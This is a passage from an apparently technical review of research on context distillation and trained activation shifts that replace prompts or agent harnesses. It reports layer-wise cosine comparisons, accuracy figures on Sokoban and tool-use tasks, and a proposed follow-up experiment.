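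Wang and colleagues made part of this comparison on a Qwen3-4B student they had trained with on-policy context distillation on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On 16 puzzles, the model wrote an answer without its context, and they processed that answer again with the context. They computed the cosine between the two sets of activations at each layer. In the original model, the activations with and without the context drifted further apart from the middle layers onward. Distillation narrowed this gap but did not close it.

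One would expect this if the student had already absorbed part of the context's effect through a shared pathway, but also if training had made the student less responsive to that context. The comparison measures how far the returning context moves the student, but not whether P and B point the same way.

The student's behaviour did not saturate either. It won 51.8% of its games without the context but only 40.6% with the context back, slightly below the prompted original's 43.0%. Wang and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy, with many correct answers overturned, in 8 of their 14 combinations of model and task. When they trained the student to give the same answers with and without the context, the cosine rose above about 0.997 at every layer, and the student scored almost the same with the context (50.5%) as without it (51.3%). The cosines come from a single model and task, and cosines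 between whole activations can be high even when the small remaining difference matters a great deal.

Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Harness*, replaced instructions with trained shifts in activations, without changing the model's weights. They add a small rank-8 shift, which depends on the current activation, to the output of every layer. They train it on answers the frozen model writes with the instruction in its prompt, much as in prompt baking. In 8 of 10 settings, the shift recovered at least half of the instruction's gain in accuracy. It also reproduced the instructed behaviour. When the instruction was to break problems into numbered steps, the shift raised the average number of steps from 0 to 4.6, compared with 4.5 for the instruction itself. Their main comparison tests the shifted model only without the instruction, not with it restored.

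Li and colleagues come closer to re-prompting in another experiment, which uses a harness, the instructions and tool rules that surround a model when it acts as an agent. They trained a shift on successful runs under a harness and tested it on 95 questions that require several tool calls. The shifted model answered about 3 more questions correctly than the unshifted one with the harness, and about 9 more without it. They call this partial substitution, meaning the shift makes some of the corrections the harness would otherwise make. The shift also worked best at a lower strength with the harness (0.25) than without it (0.35 to 0.70). An overlap between the effects of the shift and the harness would explain both results, but the differences amount to a few questions, and individual answers varied between identical runs.

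The strength of Li and colleagues' shift can be changed while the model runs, so it would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could restore the original instruction, vary the strength of the shift, and record the activations at each setting. This would show the combined effect of the instruction and its trained replacement without training a new model for each setting.
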